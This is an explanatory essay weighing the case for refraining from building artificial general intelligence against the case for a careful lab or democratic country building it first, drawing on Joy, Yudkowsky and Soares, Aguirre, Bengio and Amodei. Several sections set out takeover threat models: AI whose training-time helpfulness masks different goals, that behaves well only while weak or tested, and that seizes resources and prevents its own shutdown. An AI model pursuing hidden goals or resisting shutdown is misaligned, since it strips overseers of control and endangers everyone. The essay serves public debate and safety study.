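# Whether to Build Artificial General Intelligence: The Case for Refraining and the Case for Building It First

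## What the choice is and who faces it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would match or exceed skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and people have argued for about 25 years over whether anyone should. People on both sides fear the technology, and some of those building it have signed a warning that it could cause human extinction. Some people think nobody should ever build AGI, while others would wait until someone can show that it is safe. Others expect that somebody will build it regardless, and conclude that a careful company or a democratic country should build it first. Some want development to slow down without stopping, and others argue that delay could mean more deaths from diseases that AGI might cure.

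There is no agreed test for AGI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, defines it as an AI "as good as, or better than, a human expert for basically any cognitive task", leaving out tasks that need a body. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI" and describes "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Superintelligence would greatly exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The distinction matters because people who want restraint want to stop at different points. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called for a halt to training any model stronger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The institute's later Statement on Superintelligence (2025)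 concerns only superintelligence, so a person could sign it and still favour building AGI.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI clearly qualify. Training starts with pretraining, the stage that uses the most compute, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Pretraining matters to the dispute because each run is large and expensive and has a start date, which makes it an obvious thing to postpone or forbid. Later stages shape how the model behaves, but nobody writes that behaviour line by line. Bengio points out that engineers design how the system learns, and that what it then learns is complex and hard to inspect. This creates the problem of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it.

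Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. In Bengio's scenario, a developer that has trained one AI able to match the best human AI researchers can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it without a break. This multiplies the developer's research workforce, which then builds a better system that speeds up the next round. He thinks the step from AGI to superintelligence might take only months. The loop requires skill at AI research and little else, so it could begin before any system meets his definition of AGI. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, argues that once models are more capable than the humans who train them, the humans have by definition lost the ability to impose their will. This doesn't follow by definition, since less capable people do sometimes keep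 more capable ones in check, but it conveys what people are afraid of.

### The options, from strictest to loosest

The order below follows how much AI development would cease.

1. Permanent renunciation. Nobody builds AGI, and no later discovery reopens the matter. The software designer Bill Joy (2000) came close to this with what he called "relinquishment", which meant limiting dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".
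2. Prohibition until conditions are met. The ban has an exit, such as a scientific consensus that the thing is safe, or public consent. If nobody can ever meet the condition, this turns into permanent renunciation, so a good deal hangs on who judges the evidence and how much they demand.
3. Coordinated slowdown, or pacing. Developers carry on, but more slowly and together, so that safety work can keep up. Martin describes the hope as adding "just enough drag" to get safeguards in place in time. A halt of fixed length that binds everyone, like the six months in the 2023 letter, is stricter than this while it lasts and milder than a ban, because it ends on a date whether or not anyone has learned anything.
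4. Unilateral pause. One developer or country stops or delays while its rivals carry on. Anthropic supplied a small example in November 2026, when it moved the start of pretraining for its next model to January 2027. The delay is at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and the company wants the time to protect its models' weights (the internal values a model learns in training) and to improve alignment. Smaller research runs continue in the meantime.
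5. Building first. A company or country tries to reach AGI before rivals that it trusts less.

These are courses of action, and one person can support several at once. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also asks the whole industry to slow down and announces a delay at his own company, Anthropic. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is conditional abstention, but it reverses the burden of proof in the 2023 letter, whose signatories wanted developers to show safety before continuing.

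### Four possible abstainers

Abstention means deliberately not building AGI. A researcher can abstain by declining or leaving a job, a company by declining to train a model, a state by banning the work within its borders or ending its own programme, and the whole world by agreeing not to build AGI. People on both sides often switch from one of these actors to another in the middle of an argument, which can make the argument invalid.

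Here is an example with invented numbers. Two companies are equally close to AGI, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful one builds it first and 20% if the careless one does. If everyone refrains, AGI poses no risk, so people who want to survive might well choose that. But if the careful company can only decide for itself, staying in means either company may win, and the risk averages 15%. If it quits, the careless company wins and the risk is 20%. The danger of AGI is therefore a reason for the whole world to stop, but also a reason for the careful company to continue if its rival will.

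But small changes to the example can remove the reason to stay. Suppose that rivalry makes both companies cut corners, which adds ten percentage points to each figure. Staying in then means an average risk of 25%, and quitting lowers it to 20%, because the remaining company no longer has a rival. Or suppose that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, so the risk is 20% whoever builds it. Then the careful company doesn't reduce the risk by staying. Much of the disagreement between abstainers and builders is about which set of numbers is closest to the truth.

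Bengio sees the underlying difficulty as one of coordination, because humanity "is not a single mind but billions of them", divided among companies and countries with their own aims. If humanity could act as one, it could decline to run any experiment with a real chance of producing an uncontrolled AGI, and it would not strictly need to solve alignment. Martin sees the same problem among the AI companies, none of which wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage.

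Restraint by a single actor is not always futile or self-defeating. Joy's favourite precedent is the United States' unilateral, unconditional decision to stop developing biological weapons. Such weapons would have taken enormous effort to create, but others could then have copied them easily, so the country would have been creating a threat to itself. That reasoning did not depend on what the Soviet Union did. It applies to AGI only to the extent that AGI would endanger its own builder. The United States also gave up no profitable industry, whereas, as Joy recognised, the technologies that worried him had obvious commercial uses and corporations were developing them.

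Arguments about consequences are usually weakest for the individual researcher, since an employer can hire someone else. Joy instead based his readiness to quit on duty. He had always believed that more reliable software made the world safer, and he wrote that if he came to believe the opposite, he would be "morally obligated to stop this work". Someone who holds that view can resign even if they expect to be replaced quickly.

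### From Joy's essay to the extinction statement

Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems when *Wired* published his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in April 2000. He worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because the products of all three might copy themselves, which could make an accident or an attack impossible to contain. He thought computing power could make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. He considered leaving Earth, but thought this would abandon most people and that the problem might follow those who left. He also considered defensive shields, but thought they would be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. He therefore proposed giving up some lines of research, and granted that checking compliance would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, which would intrude on privacy and trade secrets.

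The essay's account of the atomic bomb bears most directly on the case for building first. The physicists at Los Alamos were driven by fear that Hitler might get nuclear weapons, but they kept working after Germany surrendered. Joy attributed this mainly to momentum, since the first test was near. If he is right, a race can continue after the threat that justified it is gone. He also knew that early attempts to place nuclear technology under international control had failed, and he warned that a race is very hard to end once it begins. Barely a month after the essay appeared in *Wired*, Extropy.org published a reply, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic and complained that Joy had ignored earlier thinking on the subject.

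The question reached a much wider public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risk, published an open letter that has 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough that any system following them would be safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Other AI work could continue. OpenAI had written that at some point the most advanced projects might need to limit the growth of the computing power they use, and the signatories replied that this point had come.

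No pause followed. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote of the companies in *The Pause Letter*, on behalf of the institute, that "if anything they have sped up". The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed* reports that Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, blamed competition, which he called a race to the bottom, but still considered the letter a success because it brought the worry into the mainstream.

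The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it when IT Brew published *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023). The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Amodei, and two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, all of whom kept building AI.

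Signing the statement and building AGI are not flatly inconsistent, though reporters immediately noticed the oddity of doing both. The statement contains no promise or demand, whereas following the pause letter would have delayed the labs by six months. A signatory who thinks that AGI will arrive anyway, or that its danger depends on who builds it and how, can sign sincerely and keep building it. Amodei gives roughly this account of himself. He says that years before Anthropic existed, he faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all", and concluded that careful choices by developers and governments could make the risks very small. People who favour abstention reply that anyone in his position would find this convenient to believe.

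### Capabilities at the end of 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days of one another in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate AI agents for eight days and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A restricted OpenAI model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Abilities remain uneven. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and AI research,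 and ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering. Full recursive self-improvement, with no human involved, is not yet possible, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), but AI already does parts of the process. Amodei wrote in June that AI models write most of the code at major AI companies, and he expected "powerful AI" if present trends held for only a year or two longer. He has an interest in that forecast, but even twice his figure is less time than treaties and laws usually take. People now argue about the choice as a practical one because of this short timeline, a summer of safety incidents, and calls for slower development from the companies' own heads.

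Legislators will soon have to take a side. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses of the US Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, though the White House may not welcome it. According to Mynavi News, one of the rules Amodei proposes for such a bill would let the authorities block the training of a model that falls short of safety standards. A government with that power could order a company to refrain from building AGI, and the company would no longer have to wonder whether its domestic rivals would refrain too.

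## The case for not building AGI

Opponents of AGI make two kinds of argument against building it. The safety argument is that nobody knows how to control such a system, so building it would probably end in disaster. The political argument is that building it would be wrong even if its makers could control it perfectly, because of what they would be doing to everyone else. Many people hold both views, but the safety argument would no longer hold if researchers proved that they could make an AGI follow instructions without fail. The political argument would then become more pressing, because somebody would own a perfectly obedient AGI.

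### The safety argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) give the best-known and starkest version of this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied the control of advanced AI for more than two decades, and Soares is its president. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die. Their claim covers AGI to the extent that AGI leads to superintelligence, as in Bengio's scenario, where AI systems that do research copy and improve themselves.

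The argument starts from how developers train these systems, which is by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the system scores well on its tasks. Many different goals could produce the same high score, and developers can't tell from the numbers which goals the system has. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and did so by giving them a taste for sweetness. Their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. Nobody watching early humans eat fruit could have predicted this, because wanting energy and wanting sweetness led to the same behaviour until people could separate the two. Similarly, an AI that learned to be helpful in training might want something that only coincided with helpfulness during training.

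The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, shares this worry. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he compares such an AI to an employee who follows every order but isn't committed to the employer's mission. The employer can't tell this employee from a committed one until the difference matters.

The comparison with evolution may be too pessimistic. Evolution could only favour whole organisms that left more descendants, whereas developers can look for a specific bad behaviour and train against it. Current models also usually do roughly what people ask. Yudkowsky and Soares don't find this reassuring, because they would expect a weak system to behave well whatever its goals. So the premise depends on how well alignment methods work on systems capable enough to know when they are being tested.

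Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if a system far more capable than us had goals that differed from ours, it would get its way. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so the system would have reason to take resources from people and prevent interference, even without ill will. They can't say how it would win, but they don't think they need to, just as an amateur can expect to lose to a strong chess program without predicting its moves. Aguirre compares people overseeing such a system to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required everyone to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not understand or correct what the company was doing.

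The comparison with chess overstates the machine's advantage, because chess players start with equal forces. Humans would start with the factories, the power stations and the weapons, and they might have other AI systems on their side. How much these advantages would help depends on how large the gap in ability becomes and how quickly it grows. If the step from AGI to superintelligence took decades, rather than the months that Bengio thinks possible, people would have time to notice trouble and respond, and this premise would be much weaker.

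The last premise is that developers get no second attempt. Engineers usually get complicated things right by learning from failures, including reactor accidents and plane crashes. Developers can only practise alignment on systems too weak to overpower them. The first real test comes with a system strong enough to do so, and if the method fails then, nobody is left to fix it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch.

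Developers can learn from the small failures of weaker systems, but a repair that works on a weak system may fail on a strong one. Aguirre also doubts that a developer would reliably stop after building something dangerous. An owner who had spent a fortune on a system would be under great pressure to use it, and someone might steal it. He therefore thinks the decision whether to build such a system has to come before development.

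Yudkowsky and Soares need all three premises to hold. To use invented numbers, someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance of catastrophe at about 73%, and someone who gives each a 50% chance should put it at 12.5%. Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty therefore requires near-certainty about every premise, which is hard to justify for a system that nobody has built. But the case for not building AGI doesn't require near-certainty. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a 12.5% chance of crashing, and a 12.5% chance of catastrophe from AGI would be a risk to everyone.

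Even Yudkowsky and Soares don't argue that AGI should never be built. Their claim applies only to AI built with methods and understanding like today's. They want a treaty that stops the work worldwide, and they hope that people with biologically enhanced intelligence could one day solve the problem.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

A much broader group has signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute released the statement on 22 October 2025, the same day Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 2,000 people had signed by then, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence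 Could Trigger Human Extinction*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute has since listed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The signatories have little in common politically. They include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for computing; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* describes the presence of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck as an attempt by the organisers to appeal to Trump's movement, while White House staff wanted fewer limits on AI.

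People who signed the same statement seem to want different things from it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) includes comments by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the actor Stephen Fry. Russell wrote that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Fry thinks that superintelligence would by definition be a power that nobody could understand or control. If Russell is right, the ban would last only until engineers can make superintelligence safe, but if Fry is right, scientists can never honestly agree that it is safe, so the ban would be permanent.

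The wording doesn't specify who would declare that a consensus exists, what share of scientists must agree, or which public has to approve. The missing threshold matters because experts now disagree about nearly every step of the safety argument. The institute's own poll covered only the United States. Hardin reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark used the second figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which doesn't follow, because people who want some regulation or have no opinion may not object to a race. The 64% figure is better evidence, and it shows majority support in one country for a conditional ban.

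The Statement requires public buy-in as well as safety, so a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would remain forbidden if the public didn't want it.

### The political argument

One reason to require public approval is that a developer of AGI risks other people's lives. The 2023 online essay *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* compares this to seizing a short-sighted person in an alley, drugging them, and performing laser eye surgery on them. The victim can now see well, but that doesn't excuse the surgeon, who risked the victim's life without consent. The developer of a risky AGI does this to billions of people, most of whom have never heard of the project, and hoping to benefit them doesn't excuse it either.

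The essay concedes that inventors can't hold a worldwide referendum before every invention. So the consent argument works only if AGI differs in some relevant way from the car and the internet, which also transformed people's lives without their permission and caused deaths. The risk of extinction is the obvious difference, but relying on it returns to the safety argument. Even if AGI were safe, its makers would choose the values it acts on, and nobody else could opt out of living in the resulting world. Some people would object to a world without work, or even to one without ageing.

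A commenter on the essay points out that its basic argument applies equally to industrialisation, and that technological progress has done more than almost anything to improve human lives. If Google built an AGI that served only Google, another company could sell one that served its customers, and customers would buy that. The commenter thinks it more reliable to make sure that somebody builds a good product than to stop everybody from building a bad one. This approach depends on several suppliers staying roughly level, and fails if one developer gets so far ahead that nobody can compete. The commenter traces the disagreement to this question of how an intelligence explosion would go.

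Consent also creates a problem for abstainers, because a worldwide ban would bind people who want AGI, including patients who would gladly accept some risk for a chance of a cure. Abstainers can answer that imposing a danger on someone is different from declining to create a benefit for them. Most people accept that difference in medicine, where a doctor may not test a promising drug on an unwilling patient to save others. But the difference becomes harder to rely on as the benefit grows. It also doesn't explain why people who oppose AGI should have a veto while people who want it have none, when a vote would at least treat both groups alike.

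The worry about power is about who would control AGI. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* gives two reasons to expect the first AGIs to obey whoever runs the project. Making a system follow instructions is probably easier than giving it good values, and people in charge of AGI projects "like power" and somewhat prefer their own values to humanity's. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* adds that obedience to one person may be simpler to build than a fair compromise among everyone's wishes. If so, the worst candidates for controlling AGI would have a head start.

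The central problem is obedience. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders or change sides. A ruler with enough obedient AI systems wouldn't need them. In a milder version of the same problem, workers lose the ability to strike when their company no longer depends on them. Better alignment doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse, because it makes the system obey its owner more reliably.

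In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre argues that a country that reached obedient AGI first would gain little unless it also stopped its rivals from getting there. The rivals would foresee this and have a motive to destroy the project first, perhaps by sabotaging training runs and attacking chip factories. They would have a motive whether or not the AGI was under control, since an uncontrolled one would threaten everybody and a controlled one would threaten its owner's adversaries. He concludes that no existing institution could house such a project without inviting attack. That may be right, but an attack wouldn't be certain, since states have let rivals acquire decisive weapons before, as the United States did when the Soviet Union built its atomic bomb.

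Trade unions, faith groups, and conservative and progressive organisations share these concerns, and in March 2026 they endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, the declaration's 34 principles fall under five themes, which include keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentration of power. The coalition also wants criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm. Some endorsers, such as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, have members whose work AI threatens even without AGI.

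### AGI as a research goal

A different objection comes from researchers who doubt that "AGI" means anything definite enough to aim at. *Position*, a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) with the subtitle "Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research", identifies six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and assume that they share a goal, when they mean different things by it.
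- Supercharging bad science: a vague target makes weak experiments and untestable claims harder to spot.
- Presuming value-neutrality: people treat the goal as purely technical, although it involves political and ethical choices.
- Goal lottery: a field adopts a goal because of money, fashion or luck rather than merit.
- Generality debt: developers rely on a system being "general" to put off deciding what it is for and how to judge it.
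- Normalised exclusion: people outside a small technical community have no say in the goals.

*Position* argues that a better definition of AGI would not be enough, mainly because the field needs many specific goals and a sharper definition would still leave it with one. The paper also argues that researchers have a duty to help the public tell hype from reality, and that the term's cultural associations now make this harder however anyone defines it. If the community must have a single high-level goal, the paper suggests supporting and benefiting people.

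This is good advice for choosing a research programme but a weak reason for a ban. A laboratory could stop using the term "AGI", pursue specific goals such as automating programming, biology and office work, and still end up with a system that does nearly all cognitive work. The paper's complaint about exclusion does support the consent argument, since it concerns who gets to choose. Its complaint about vagueness is also a problem for abstainers, because a law against AGI has to specify what it forbids.

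### How long the restraint would last

The safety argument supports abstaining only until a condition is met, and scientists could in principle meet it. The consent argument no longer applies after a fair decision to go ahead, even if some risk remains. The argument about power no longer applies once institutions exist that could hold an AGI without dominating everyone else or provoking a war. Aguirre describes such an arrangement, in which many stakeholders jointly govern an AGI that stays under control and can't turn itself into a superintelligence, but he says it isn't an option under present circumstances.

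Anyone who argues for permanent abstention has to show that no condition could ever make building AGI acceptable. One way is to argue, as Fry does, that people could never control a superintelligence. Aguirre comes close to this view. He cites Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems, which says roughly that a controller needs at least as many possible responses as the controlled system has ways to vary. He calls the impossibility of human control almost "a mathematical fact", but he admits that the formal results are less thorough than ordinary mathematical proofs, and he leaves room for a carefully constructed system with provable safety properties. The other way is to value a world run by humans for its own sake. Someone could then accept that machines would govern safely, fairly and with majority support, and still refuse to build them.

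People who oppose building AGI until it is proven safe should fund alignment research and say in advance what evidence would be enough. People who never want AGI don't have that reason to fund it, and may fear that progress on alignment will tempt others to build AGI. The two groups can campaign together for a ban, but they will disagree about whether to keep it if the research succeeds.

### Aguirre's alternative

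Most people who oppose building AGI still want to keep a good deal of AI. Aguirre has the most detailed proposal for what to build instead. He takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and considers systems that are strong in all three the most dangerous. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long or consequential tasks without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it has a wide scope, does tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and can learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best, and a general system must do this across a broad range of tasks.

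Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would be permitted. It is strong in intelligence, because it does this much better than human experts can. But it is weak in generality, because it can't draft a letter or plan an experiment, and weak in autonomy, because a biologist decides which proteins to analyze and what to do with the results.

Aguirre imagines an AGI in a research hospital. It reads every patient's data and every new medical paper, suggests diagnoses, designs treatments, manages clinical trials and arranges the staff rota. It matches the hospital's best specialists at each of these tasks and can serve several hospitals at once. He notes that a similar system could run a crime syndicate, hacking and blackmailing thousands of victims while keeping ahead of the police. Under his proposal, the hospital could still have one tool that reads scans, another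 that summarises research and a third that suggests drug molecules, and its staff would decide what to do with the results. The hospital would give up the system that combines all these steps and acts without waiting for anyone.

The rules are stricter for systems that have more of these properties. In the table below, a safety case is a documented argument that the risk from a system stays within an agreed limit.

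| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; may need an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
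| Any system above the computing caps | Forbidden unless countries agree to lift the caps | Forbidden unless countries agree to lift the caps |

So even Aguirre's call to close "the gates" to AGI is conditional. A developer that could offer the guarantees would be allowed to build a system strong in all three properties, though Aguirre doubts that anyone can offer them at present. He proposes an outright ban only on systems that exceed either of two computing limits, 10^27 arithmetic operations in training (about 50 times his estimate for GPT-4) or 10^20 operations per second when running. The limits are meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He accepts that computation is a crude measure of ability and that better methods achieve the same results with less of it each year, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limits or find another measure.

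Legal liability would take effect before the other measures. Anyone who built or ran a system strong in all three properties would be liable for the harm it caused, even if they had not been careless, and each company involved would share responsibility. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could escape these rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it came with strong enough guarantees of safety. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability of failure backed by a reason to believe it, as aviation regulators demand. A mathematical proof might provide one, for example by showing that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove such things about short programs, but nobody has done so for a large AI model.

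### The benefits of AI without AGI

AlphaFold is the best evidence that people could give up AGI without giving up the medicines and wealth it might bring. It was a major scientific advance, and it required about one hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. Aguirre says that to accelerate medicine, researchers need powerful tools rather than a server farm of digital geniuses. He also quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who guessed that models of GPT-4's size could by themselves support 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth.

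AlphaFold is a favourable example, however. Biologists had spent decades determining the shapes of proteins by experiment, so its developers had plenty of correct answers to train on and an exact way to score predictions. Much of medical research lacks these advantages. Somebody has to choose a promising question, notice that an experiment has gone wrong, and organise a trial. A narrow tool does none of these, so human researchers would still have to do them at human speed. Aguirre admits that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

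He replies that building AGI too early is the worse mistake because humanity may not survive it, whereas if humanity waits unnecessarily, it can still build AGI later and enjoy the benefits then. This argument is strong for humanity as a whole but weaker for the people alive now. His assurance that "almost everyone" will still get the rewards holds only if the wait is short, and people who die during the delay get nothing. So tools do rebut the claim that abstention would forfeit the benefits of AI, but the delay could still mean many deaths.

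### Whether tools would stay tools

The other main objection is that companies would turn their tools into agents, systems that act by themselves, because customers would pay more for agents. An assistant that drafts an email saves some time, and one that also sends it, reads the reply and books the meeting saves more. Aguirre describes the same pressure in his chapter on the dangers of AGI. A chief executive whose rivals let AI make faster and better decisions has to do the same, and ends up clicking "yes, go ahead" on proposals that nobody in the company understands.

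Making a model autonomous is also technically easy. A programmer can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent by writing software that feeds its answers back to it and carries out the actions it suggests. Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on any one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very capable general system that can't easily be made autonomous. He suggests training models to have limited planning ability or to avoid questions about what to do. Both would make the product less useful, and usefulness is the source of the pressure to add autonomy.

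His definition of autonomy covers some of this because it includes any system that somebody could easily make autonomous. A company therefore can't escape the rules by selling a passive model and leaving its customers to write the extra software. But the definition also brings today's products close to the line. If Anthropic's account of how Claude Fable 5.2 built an operating system is accurate, the model is already strong in autonomy and generality, and the only remaining question is whether it matches experts across a broad enough range of work. Some products that companies already sell may therefore be over the line, and a government that adopted the scheme would have to restrict or withdraw them.

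The objection shows that we can't rely on companies to keep to tools voluntarily. When Aguirre was writing in early 2025, companies had already named 2025 the "year of the agent". But the objection doesn't apply to a law that makes agents expensive or illegal for every competitor at once, because a company then loses no customers to a less scrupulous rival. Aguirre seems to agree. When world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in September 2026, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the talk of pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. Governments would have to enforce the tool proposal, and rival governments would have to enforce it together for the most powerful systems.

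## The case for a careful developer or a democratic country building first

Aguirre's scheme works only if governments enforce it together. Most people who favour building AGI first doubt that governments will do this in time, and they ask what a careful developer should do when nobody is going to stop the careless ones. Their answer is that it should build AGI itself, if five premises hold:

1. AGI is coming regardless. Somebody will build it whether or not this developer does.
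2. The builder's care changes the outcome. A careful builder is less likely than a careless one to cause a catastrophe.
3. This developer is more careful than whoever would otherwise get there first.
4. Its entry doesn't hasten AGI much or make its rivals more reckless.
5. The developer can spend a lead on safety. If it gets ahead, it can use the time to test and repair its systems before anyone catches up.

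If all of this is true, the careful developer lowers the risk by joining in, even if everyone would have been safer had nobody started. So a person can accept much of the safety argument against AGI and still work for an AI company. But they can't also share Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of disaster, because then the builder's care would make almost no difference.

The first premise requires only that this developer's choice has no effect on whether AGI arrives, although people often take it to mean that AGI is certain. Tegmark has described a camp within AI safety whose members say that "superintelligence is inevitable because of X" and conclude that their own side had better build it. Someone who gives a worldwide halt a 40% chance can accept the premise, as long as the chance is 40% whatever the developer does. But if the developer's refusal would noticeably improve the odds of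 a halt, even someone who thinks AGI is nearly certain should reject the premise.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic used the argument

OpenAI began with a bare version of this reasoning. In May 2015, some months before the company existed, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman assumed that a new organisation would be a better steward than Google, and he didn't discuss whether a second well-funded laboratory would speed everyone up. OpenAI did acknowledge the danger of a race in its 2018 Charter.

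Amodei left OpenAI because he feared that it didn't take the dangers seriously enough, according to Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas. Amodei then co-founded Anthropic for much the same reasons that had led to OpenAI's founding. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) quotes the company describing its strategy as "a calculated bet". Anthropic believes that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to others. This argument includes the first three premises but not the claims about haste and about using a lead.

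Amodei gives a fuller defence of the premise that care matters than of the premise that powerful AI is inevitable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable", mainly because many organisations could build powerful AI. In his November essay, he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether criminals can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and on how its developer tests them. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

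The claim to be more careful than one's rivals is the easiest to abuse. Altman wanted a safer builder than Google, and Amodei wanted a safer one than OpenAI. Both may have been right, but nearly any founder can believe this about themselves, and each one who acts on it adds another competitor. The 2023 post *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* suggests a way to make such reasoning accountable: a lab that builds AGI only because of its circumstances should publicly state those circumstances and which verifiable changes in the world would lead it to consider stopping. One commenter doubted that the labs really wish they didn't have to build AGI. That doubt is fair, because a company can sincerely believe it should build first and also want the profits.

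Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if he came to think safe AI was impossible. That is a condition of this kind, but it concerns only the premise about care. If a developer builds because others will, it also needs to say what it would do if they stopped.

### Race to the top

Anthropic doesn't rest its case entirely on being first. Amodei's "race to the top" means competing on safety so that rivals copy good practice, and he denies that it means rushing to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe one. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry.

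His best example is recruitment. Many people who accept jobs at Anthropic do so because of a responsible practice there, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has seen similar effects with customers and journalists, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He thinks people underestimate it because it happens quietly and nobody coordinates it.

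This mechanism should work best for practices that recruits notice and rivals can copy cheaply. A company is probably less likely to copy an expensive practice, such as holding back a profitable model for six months, because the goodwill of a few recruits would have to outweigh the lost revenue. The evidence for the mechanism's strength is mostly Amodei's own account of hiring, and he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

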